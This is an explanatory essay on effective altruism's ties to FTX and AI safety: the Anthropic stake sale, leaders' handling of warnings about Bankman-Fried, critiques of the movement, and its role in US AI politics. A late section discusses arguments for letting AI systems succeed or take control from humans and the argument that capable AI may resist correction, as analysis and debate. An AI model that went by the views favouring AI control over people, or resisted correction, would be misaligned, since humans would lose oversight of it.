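FTX's stake in Anthropic was by far its most valuable asset connected with AI safety. The American Bankruptcy Institute put the stake at about 7.8% of Anthropic by late 2023. The estate sold it in two parts in 2024. The first brought in $884 million, and the largest buyer was a company linked to Abu Dhabi's government, which paid nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The rest sold for $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale*. The total of about $1.3 billion went towards repaying creditors, not to AI safety.

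Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, bought nearly $100 million of the estate's Anthropic shares. Just before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that the buyers stood to gain about 26 times what the estate had received. A donor who had kept the shares could have given away nearly nine times what Moskovitz and Tuna had donated by late 2025. But prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to pay for his investments, so he had no right to give the proceeds to anyone.

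The sale helped make it possible to repay FTX's customers. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives two other reasons, the recovery of cryptocurrency prices and the work of lawyers and accountants who reconstructed FTX's records. Customers missed that recovery because the estate valued their holdings at the low prices of November 2022. The repayment also doesn't mean that their money was safe all along, and taking their savings to invest was theft even though the investment was lucky.

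### What did the movement's leaders know?

Alameda's managers had tried to remove Bankman-Fried at a meeting in April 2018, a year before FTX existed. They accused him of misreporting numbers, failing to tell investors about poor results and taking dangerous shortcuts with the accounts. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote in a document prepared for the meeting. They offered to buy him out. When he refused, four managers resigned, along with about half the firm's 30 employees.

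Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky. Naia Bouscal, an engineer at Alameda, said that MacAskill treated the matter as one person's word against another's and "basically took Sam's side". Bouscal was a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, and most of TIME's other sources were anonymous. But TIME also reviewed emails in which a senior effective altruist described raising concerns with MacAskill and hearing him dismiss them as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre would not say why.

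None of these people warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the managers had left. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, one of the former employees points out that staff who resigned before FTX existed could not have known directly how it treated its customers. This is a good defence against the charge that the movement's leaders knew about the fraud, but it does little to justify MacAskill's message to Musk, because someone who had heard several colleagues call a man dishonest had reason not to vouch for him, even without suspecting a crime.

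In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill explained that he had only wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk, and had been in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his vast fortune. He also explained that he had said so little for more than a year because his own lawyers advised silence, and the law firm investigating Effective Ventures came close to saying it would resign if he published what he had drafted.

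### The investigations

After the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read tens of thousands of messages and documents. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Halperin, who led the work and had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years, publicly confirmed this summary (Halperin, 2023). Effective Ventures has not published the findings themselves, to protect witnesses' confidences and its own legal privilege.

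The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), an official British investigation of Effective Ventures' UK branch, found that the trustees had acted quickly and properly once FTX failed. It was more critical of how the charity had handled conflicts of interest before then. Beckstead and MacAskill were both trustees while they worked for or advised the charity's donor, and it was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for the charity or the donor. Until October 2022, the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest when they joined. The commission found no evidence that the two men, who both resigned during the inquiry, had acted against the charity's interests.

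Neither investigation publicly answered TIME's question of whether the leaders had handled the warnings badly. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from Effective Ventures' board over this and other disagreements, called for an outside investigation with published results. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024) also argued for an outside investigation.

Robinson opposed it. The Mintz investigation and related legal work had already cost over $750,000, and he expected that people with something to lose would talk only if their evidence stayed anonymous, which would make the results hard to trust. These are serious difficulties. He also doubted that an outsider could understand the community well enough to reach conclusions its members would find compelling, but this objection is weaker because Mintz was also an outsider and Effective Ventures relied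 heavily on its findings.

### Reforms

Effective Ventures had grown much faster than its management. Its projects had combined budgets of over $100 million, but in mid-2022 it had no chief executive and only one in-house lawyer, who had just started. After FTX collapsed, it appointed chief executives for both branches, replaced every member of both boards, hired experienced finance staff and made it easier to report misconduct. It also began checking the background of anyone likely to donate more than $50,000.

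Robinson thinks those checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX. The software searches mainly for legal cases and published reports of wrongdoing, and in early 2022 Bankman-Fried's public record was flattering. Effective Ventures also became more willing to refuse money because of judgments about a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. That change might have helped more, because the complaints from Alameda were evidence about Bankman-Fried's character.

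The largest reform was to break up Effective Ventures. In December 2023 it announced that all its projects would become independent, with their own boards and staff, so that a scandal at one could no longer bankrupt or silence the others. The reforms did less to reduce the movement's dependence on a few rich donors, which changes to charities' boards could not have fixed.

### How effective altruists reacted

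Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists a month after the collapse and again a year later. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered in December 2022, and its *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 who answered between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024.

| | December 2022 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the community, out of 10 | 6.99 after the collapse | 6.77 |
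| Trust | 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders | 41% agreed that the movement had a vacuum of leadership |
| Using the name | 38% were less likely to associate with the movement publicly | 31% had stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas |
| Change | 39% wanted the community to look very different | 46% wanted more change than there had been |

In the first survey, respondents remembered being about half a point more satisfied before the collapse. That difference is larger than it sounds, because most answers on such scales fall between about 6 and 9. In the second, 39% said they had become less involved over the past year and 29% said more involved. Most respondents still trusted 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but trust in the last two had slipped a little since the first survey, and the centre was clearly the least trusted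 of the three.

The people who cared most about AI were the least shaken by the collapse. In 2022, survey respondents who gave higher priority to longtermist causes had fewer concerns, trusted the main organisations more and wanted less change in the community. Those who favoured global poverty and mental health tended to have more concerns, less trust and a stronger desire for change. If they were also more likely to leave, the collapse may have shifted the movement a little further towards AI, even though it cost AI safety a great deal of money.

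By 2024 average satisfaction had recovered to 7.11, close to its 2020 level of 7.26. But surveys of members miss the people who have left. If 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7.3 and the 15 unhappiest, who average 4, leave, the average among the other 85 rises to about 7.9 even though nobody has become happier. Far fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, and nobody knows how many of the missing respondents had left the movement and how many had just tired of surveys.

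FTX was only one of many complaints. A year after the collapse, 13% of those who explained their dissatisfaction cited FTX as a very important reason, while 16% cited too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. Two scandals in 2023 involved AI safety more directly. About 4% mentioned the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and about 1% mentioned Nonlinear, a small organisation that helped to start AI safety projects. Former employees accused Nonlinear of mistreating them, which it disputed.

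### Did the fraud follow from the philosophy?

Bankman-Fried was unusually open about his appetite for risk. In a 2022 interview, Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some qualifications, to play it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, about one in 840.

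Bankman-Fried reasoned that a second $10 billion would add little to a billionaire's own comfort but might save nearly as many lives as the first, so a donor should accept gambles that a selfish person would refuse. This is sensible advice for a small donor, since other people's gifts will make up for any loss, but it was bad advice for him because dozens of organisations had made plans around his money and had nobody to replace it. In the 2024 EA Survey, the average answer about risk was neutral, which suggests that most effective altruists are less willing to take risks than he was.

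Willingness to gamble does not by itself explain gambling with other people's deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the most direct evidence on this. She testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that outlook. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account is consistent with his public remarks about risk. But Bankman-Fried, who is not an ideal witness either, told a *Vox* journalist just after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

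The movement had published plenty of advice against this sort of reasoning. 80,000 Hours told readers that it was nearly always a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill warned that people have often done terrible things believing they were doing good. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that the wish to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud", and that people who see themselves as the exception are fooling themselves. He had thought it unlikely that anyone would misuse the movement's ideas so badly, but conceded that he "was probably wrong".

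Critics reply that such advice is weak protection if the underlying theory is that people should do whatever has the best expected results. The rule against fraud is then only a prediction that fraud will turn out badly, and somebody with enough confidence can predict otherwise. Imagine a trader who secretly borrows $8 billion from customers in the hope of making $20 billion for charity. If the plan fails, the customers lose their money and the scandal does further damage, D. With a 50% chance of success, the expected gain in billions is

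0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × (8 + D)

which is negative if the scandal does more than $12 billion of damage. A trader who puts the chance of success at 95% will go ahead unless the damage exceeds $372 billion. The person who most wants to commit the fraud gets to choose the percentage.

This seems right as a criticism of pure maximising. It has less force against the version of effective altruism that MacAskill now favours, which puts moral constraints first, because a real constraint against stealing holds whatever the percentage. But the movement has no way to make its richest donors accept those constraints.

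A reader of MacAskill's reflections blamed the philosophy, arguing that effective altruists are about a millionth of the world's population but had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That second figure depends on a single case, and a fairer comparison would be with people who control billions of dollars. The managers who quit Alameda are better evidence of whether the philosophy was to blame. They were also effective altruists who had joined to earn money for the same causes, and they thought Bankman-Fried's conduct was intolerable.

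The philosophy probably made it easier for Bankman-Fried to see recklessness as generosity, but his connections in the movement helped him more. He found his first investors and employees through them, and the reputation he gained in the movement then shielded him from their criticism. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for the movement's organisations later.

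## Do critics show that AI safety rests on a harmful ideology?

Some people blame Bankman-Fried's fraud on the ideas of effective altruism, and some critics argue that the ideas behind AI safety also lead to bad conduct. They say that the field's ideas descend from eugenics, that its warnings of extinction distract from the harms AI already causes, that a few rich people chose its priorities without a mandate, and that its ethics could favour replacing humans with machines. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

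### From eugenics to AI

In 2023 Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru began to describe the beliefs behind modern AI as TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds; extropianism, an early transhumanist movement; singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman machines will soon transform the world; cosmism, the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through space; and rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They published their full case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, gives their conclusion that the framework behind much of the race for AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

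Gebru and Torres trace this tradition to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist whose followers hoped to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Julian Huxley, a British biologist, links the two waves. He promoted transhumanism under that name in the 1950s and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The extropians revived transhumanism in the late 1980s, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were active among them before they helped found AI safety.

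Gebru and Torres think the old attitudes survived along with the ideas. Torres gives examples in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Bostrom once sent the extropians' mailing list a racist email claiming that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres objects that he did not retract the claim. Bostrom also listed as a possible existential risk a future in which less intellectually talented people have more children and humanity slowly becomes less intelligent. Torres also cites a former member's report that leaders of effective altruism tested a scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

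The critics' history is partly right. Ingrid Dunér, a historian at Lund University, studied Huxley's papers and the later transhumanists. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), Dunér finds real continuity between Huxley and these transhumanists. For instance, some recent philosophers argue that evolution adapted people to small societies and that biomedical enhancement should now be used to improve their morals. Dunér considers this virtually identical to the argument that Huxley and like-minded eugenicists made.

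But Dunér also finds differences between Huxley and the newer transhumanists. Huxley cared about improving the species, while they want individuals to be free to alter their own bodies. Some of them also imagine a future without organic life, which Huxley never did. The idea that machines might succeed us came from other sources, including the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote in 1962 that the tool we had invented was our successor. Eugenics is therefore an ancestor of transhumanism, but it is much less clear that the fear of AI descends from it.

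Some critics make claims that the history doesn't support. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment, reports a claim that all concerns about alignment are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. But people raised such concerns decades before the extropians' mailing list existed. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want.

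### Does an idea's origin matter?

Even a complete history of these ideas would not show that the fear of AI is mistaken. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists routinely use, including to study racial discrimination. Huxley was the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, and hardly anyone dismisses its work because of him.

A better test is whether the argument itself has eugenic premises. The usual argument for AI risk is that a system more capable than people may have the wrong goals and resist correction. This argument includes no claims about heredity and no ranking of human beings. It does rely on an idea of machine capability, and critics are right to distrust loose descriptions of "intelligence" as a single quantity like IQ. But researchers can avoid such descriptions by measuring capability by the tasks a system can complete,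 as METR does.

A movement's origins matter more when people inherit an assumption from them without noticing it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the TESCREAL thesis in this way, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not really include black and other marginalised people. That is a fair concern about plans for a distant utopia. It has less force against efforts to prevent extinction, since an AI that killed everyone would kill marginalised people too.

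### What the acronym hides

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, gives the fullest reply to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan concedes that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI leads to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that our descendants could settle other stars. Someone unfamiliar with these assumptions may find the debate baffling.

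Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone in the debate as a believer in all seven ideas. Truthdig defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of them. Seven ideas allow 120 combinations of two or more, and two people can both qualify without sharing any belief. For example, an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and wants to protect future generations from climate change would qualify, as would a rationalist who wants to live forever and has never given to charity.

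James Hughes, who heads a futurist think tank, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticise the TESCREAL label from the left. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) interviewed them about their essay, whose title pairs the attack on TESCREAL with conspiracy theories. The comparison seems unfair to Torres and Gebru on the overlaps, many of which are public and well documented. For example, Bostrom was an extropian, and Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind. The comparison is more reasonable as a criticism of moving from "these people know one another" to "these ideas drive the AI race".

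Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, though they allow that many people in the race don't hold them. They have a good case for the early years, when few ordinary investors would have paid for AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI both got money from people who expected a singularity or feared one. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and profit now seems enough to keep the race going, since the companies would still have customers and shareholders if every longtermist resigned.

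The best argument in Gebru and Torres's *First Monday* paper is that nobody can properly test a system intended to do everything. This argument does not depend on the paper's claims about eugenics. An engineer can check whether a bridge carries the traffic its designers expect, but an AGI has no list of uses to check it against. Gebru and Torres would prefer systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose. Many people in AI safety share this worry, and some favour similar policies. Brennan points out that Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

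### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from biased hiring software, police surveillance and disinformation. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

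Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risks from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed each participant either nothing or five headlines with short introductions, which were all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

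The table compares people who read the headlines about existential risk with people who read nothing:

| Average change in rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
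| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

If the critics were right about individuals, the three rows on immediate harm should show clear falls. Only one figure fell, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study, so even if none of the effects were real, the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two false positives on average (27 × 0.05 = 1.35). When they asked a larger sample the same question a few weeks later, the fall did not recur. In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

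This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, at least at first. It doesn't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a funder with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, therefore goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"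 reduce alertness to present problems.

Experts don't seem to divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose three of 24 risks as the most worrying for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk on average. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), dangerous AI capabilities (21.6%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). These include both harms that exist now and ones that may come, though the five-year horizon probably favoured the nearer ones.

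### Money and laws

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety was never available to AI ethics. Without its AI programme, Coefficient Giving would probably have spent more on pandemics, malaria or farmed animals.

The complaint that AI safety takes resources from AI ethics is harder to dismiss for public money and researchers' time, because the two fields do compete for those. The clearest example is the $20 million pool at America's National Science Foundation, but that was only about 0.2% of what the foundation spends in a year. Nobody has counted the researchers who moved from studying discrimination to studying alignment, or those who came to AI ethics after warnings of catastrophe got them interested in AI. Without those numbers, the claim that AI safety has left AI ethics with fewer researchers is plausible but unproven.

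The evidence from government policy is mixed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets extra rules for the most capable general models, but it also bans social scoring and restricts police use of face recognition, so legislators who had heard a great deal about extinction still acted on surveillance. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Critics had feared this kind of narrowing, but national security and a new American administration hostile to work on bias may explain it better than longtermism does.

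*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each step of the argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction. Critics say this talk creates hype, which draws investment into AI and attention away from its harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. It gives more weight to the critics' point that technology executives can use talk of distant dangers to resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves. It also accepts that such talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not exist yet, and played down current harms. Critics could reasonably object to a company that spoke this way, but the objection hardly applies to an advocate who wants the company regulated.

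### Who gave the donors a mandate?

The objection from democracy would apply even if every grant were wise. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis made a hostile version of it in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in October 2026 in the *New Republic*, a left-wing American magazine. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. That may describe some of the movement's admirers, but it fits Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna badly, since they are giving away most of their fortune.

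Academic critics of philanthropy make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, describes large foundations as a form of private power over public life. Voters cannot remove a donor, and a foundation has no competitors that could put it out of business. The public also pays part of the cost, since an American in the top tax bracket who gives away $100 can save up to about $35 in income tax, though limits on deductions reduce this for many of the very rich. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar argument about existential risk, saying it was undemocratic for a small, unrepresentative group with unusual beliefs about technology to dominate the study of dangers that concern everyone.

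AI safety is especially open to this criticism because one couple provides at least five-sixths of the movement's funding for work on catastrophic risks. Donors and charity leaders can also act without consulting the movement's members. Torres recalls that Effective Ventures paid $18.5 million for a grand house in Oxfordshire to host conferences, and that most effective altruists learned of the purchase only because Torres posted about it. A public body would at least have had to justify such a purchase to an elected committee.

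Reich also argues in foundations' defence that they can pay for slow, uncertain experiments that governments and companies avoid, because they answer to neither voters nor customers. The public can later decide whether to adopt the results. AI safety fits this description well, since private donors paid for it first and Britain set up its public institute later. Paying a researcher to study alignment also doesn't force anyone to do anything, whereas an AI company that tries to build a superhuman machine imposes a risk on the whole world and has no mandate either.

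Advocates have an even better answer when they ask governments to decide, because a legislature can reject what they ask for. MIRI now tries to persuade governments and the public to halt work on superhuman AI, and the demonstrators outside Anthropic in November 2026 wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to ask only for what an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, which would keep policy within limits that voters already accept.

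That answer is incomplete, because donors still influence what the legislature hears. If a politician asks five experts about AI and the same foundation has funded four of them, the politician may mistake one donor's judgment for a consensus. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that many voters would put the immediate harms first. A campaigner who appeals to democracy has to accept that ranking or change people's minds openly. No single government can speak for everyone at risk, either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy groups in the global North define the danger, although disinformation is already doing harm in countries such as Kenya. Brennan admits that the discussion needs more people who did not obsessively read science fiction at 16. Meeting the paper's objection would require some international process, and effective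 altruists could help by funding experts who disagree with them.

### Would utilitarians let AI replace us?

The charge about replacing humanity comes from inside AI safety. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made it in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He criticizes total utilitarianism, which adds up the happiness of every conscious being, whatever its species. He believes this view is common at AI companies and could lead people there to risk human extinction.

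Hendrycks starts from the possibility that AI systems become conscious and turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people do. If a unit of energy could give humans a wellbeing of 1 or machines a wellbeing of 100, someone who cares only about total wellbeing would give all the energy to the machines. Philosophers call a being that gains this much more from resources than others do a "utility monster", and have long used the idea as an objection to utilitarianism. Hendrycks worries that an AI company might build one.

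Bostrom and Carl Shulman call beings of this kind super-beneficiaries. In the compromise Hendrycks takes from their paper, the machines receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. He compares this to life in a terrarium, which is a little unfair, as 0.01% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 10 million stars. On the figures above, a utilitarian who accepts the compromise gives up only about 0.01% of the possible total, so even a slight doubt about machine happiness should be enough to justify it.

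His better argument is that nobody will control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a bargain. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 50. A future under AI control, in which humans may die out, is worth 100 if the machines are conscious and happy, and 0 if they feel nothing. If p is the probability that they are happy, the AI future has an expected value of 100p, and the utilitarian should hand over control when p exceeds 50%. If there is also a 10% chance that the machines suffer, at a value of −100, p must exceed 60%. This reasoning protects human survival only while the estimates favour it, and it has the same weakness when a trader's confidence decides whether fraud is justified.

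But a utilitarian also has a strong reason to wait. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that raising the probability that the future goes well by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Anyone who takes that seriously should be happy to keep humans in charge for centuries while researchers find out whether machines are conscious. Hendrycks expects some utilitarians to reject this if they fear that human control would become permanent, and he cites writers who already favour giving AI more authority. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, though, as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single dictator.

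The essay has much less evidence about how many people think this way. Hendrycks relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These are one person's impressions, and AI professionals are a much larger group than effective altruists. Hendrycks describes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner who says we should not resist succession to AI, as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He also lists Anthropic staff with ties to effective altruism, but concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

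### How effective altruists answered

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the original poster disagreed with Hendrycks's conclusions but called the essay excellent and well informed, and thought effective altruists had to be ready to answer it. One reader replied that the movement was almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian could easily want humans to stay in control, since AI might feel nothing or might suffer. Another thought creating a flourishing, conscious AI would be good but saw no reason it should require wiping out humanity.

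That reader also argued that people who want happy machines still have to solve alignment first, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals and not care about anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Utilitarians therefore have the same practical reason as everyone else to support safety research. Someone replied that an AI could aim to make itself happy and succeed while killing us. The objection is sound, but that outcome would be a lucky accident, and a utilitarian would be foolish to count on it.

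A few effective altruists accept the premise that troubles Hendrycks. They reason that an impartial longtermist has no basic preference for a human future over an equally happy machine one, although extinction would still be a disaster for everyone alive when it happened. Most of the movement concludes from its principles that AI calls for caution. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett complains that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" value that unites effective altruists more than their other values do. He disagrees with them about this but still considers himself an effective altruist. His complaint is useful evidence of the movement's caution because he has no reason to exaggerate that caution to defend the movement.

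Hendrycks's own proposals have problems too. He recommends eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. It explains why parents may put their children first, but one forum reader noticed that the paper on eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Most people would find that at least as repugnant as the conclusions Hendrycks attributes to utilitarians.

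He also calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the American government might one day block it within AI companies. Judging employees by their moral philosophy would endanger freedom of thought, and people could hide what they believe. A law against giving AI systems power that humans cannot take back would address the danger more directly and would bind accelerationists and careless executives as well as utilitarians.

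## How did effective altruism become a target in American politics?

Before autumn 2023, American politicians who had heard of effective altruism probably knew it through Sam Bankman-Fried. Then the news site Politico published two investigations into Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy, and opponents of AI regulation began calling their adversaries effective altruists. By 2026, members of Trump's cabinet were using the label too.

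### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised the report, said that a fellow worked for each of the three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, decide how to regulate AI. Another, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to require AI companies to have licences. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately.

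Most of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that gives technical people about ten weeks of part-time training and then places them in an office for a year or two. Horizon pays most fellows a base salary of $105,000, so the office gets a specialist at no cost. A 1970 law permits this, and scientific societies have been sending fellows to Congress since the 1970s.

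Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, which ranged from checking AI tools for fairness to running a programme of free Covid tests. He also said that Open Philanthropy had always kept its distance and would be one donor among several.

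Horizon's finances were less independent than its policy. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate organisation. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows.

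Nobody seriously disputes who paid the fellows or where they worked, but the evidence that they changed the law is much weaker. The Examiner's best example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not reply when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to the arrangement whatever the fellows do, because their funder has an interest in the laws they work on. His objection is reasonable, and it applies to any donor with a similar interest who pays for congressional staff.

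### RAND and Biden's order

Politico's second report, in December 2023, was about RAND, a think tank that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Its president, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET. In October President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Politico found that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts for the order, especially for the section with those requirements. A RAND spokesman said the think tank had offered initial recommendations. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that he described RAND's job as researching important subjects and sharing the research.

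Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND are on the public record. It gave $5.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, another $10.5 million followed in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from the government, so it did not depend on the $16 million, but that was a large sum for one new programme.

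In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an explanation. He was right about the $16 million, and he noted that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. But he wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic; its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also called Matheny a trustee of Anthropic, a post Matheny had left nine months earlier. Cruz's larger charge was that the order would let the government decide what Americans could see and share. That had little to do with effective altruists, who mainly wanted the government to know about dangerous models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

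### The accelerationists

Meanwhile, a movement whose name made fun of effective altruism had emerged in Silicon Valley. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began in summer 2022 with posts by a pseudonymous blogger, Beff Jezos. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. He started from the second law of thermodynamics, under which energy tends to spread out. Life and civilisation speed this up, so accelerationists conclude that people should build more powerful technology as fast as they can. Few people joined because of this argument, and the physics doesn't support its conclusion, since a tendency of matter doesn't determine what is good.

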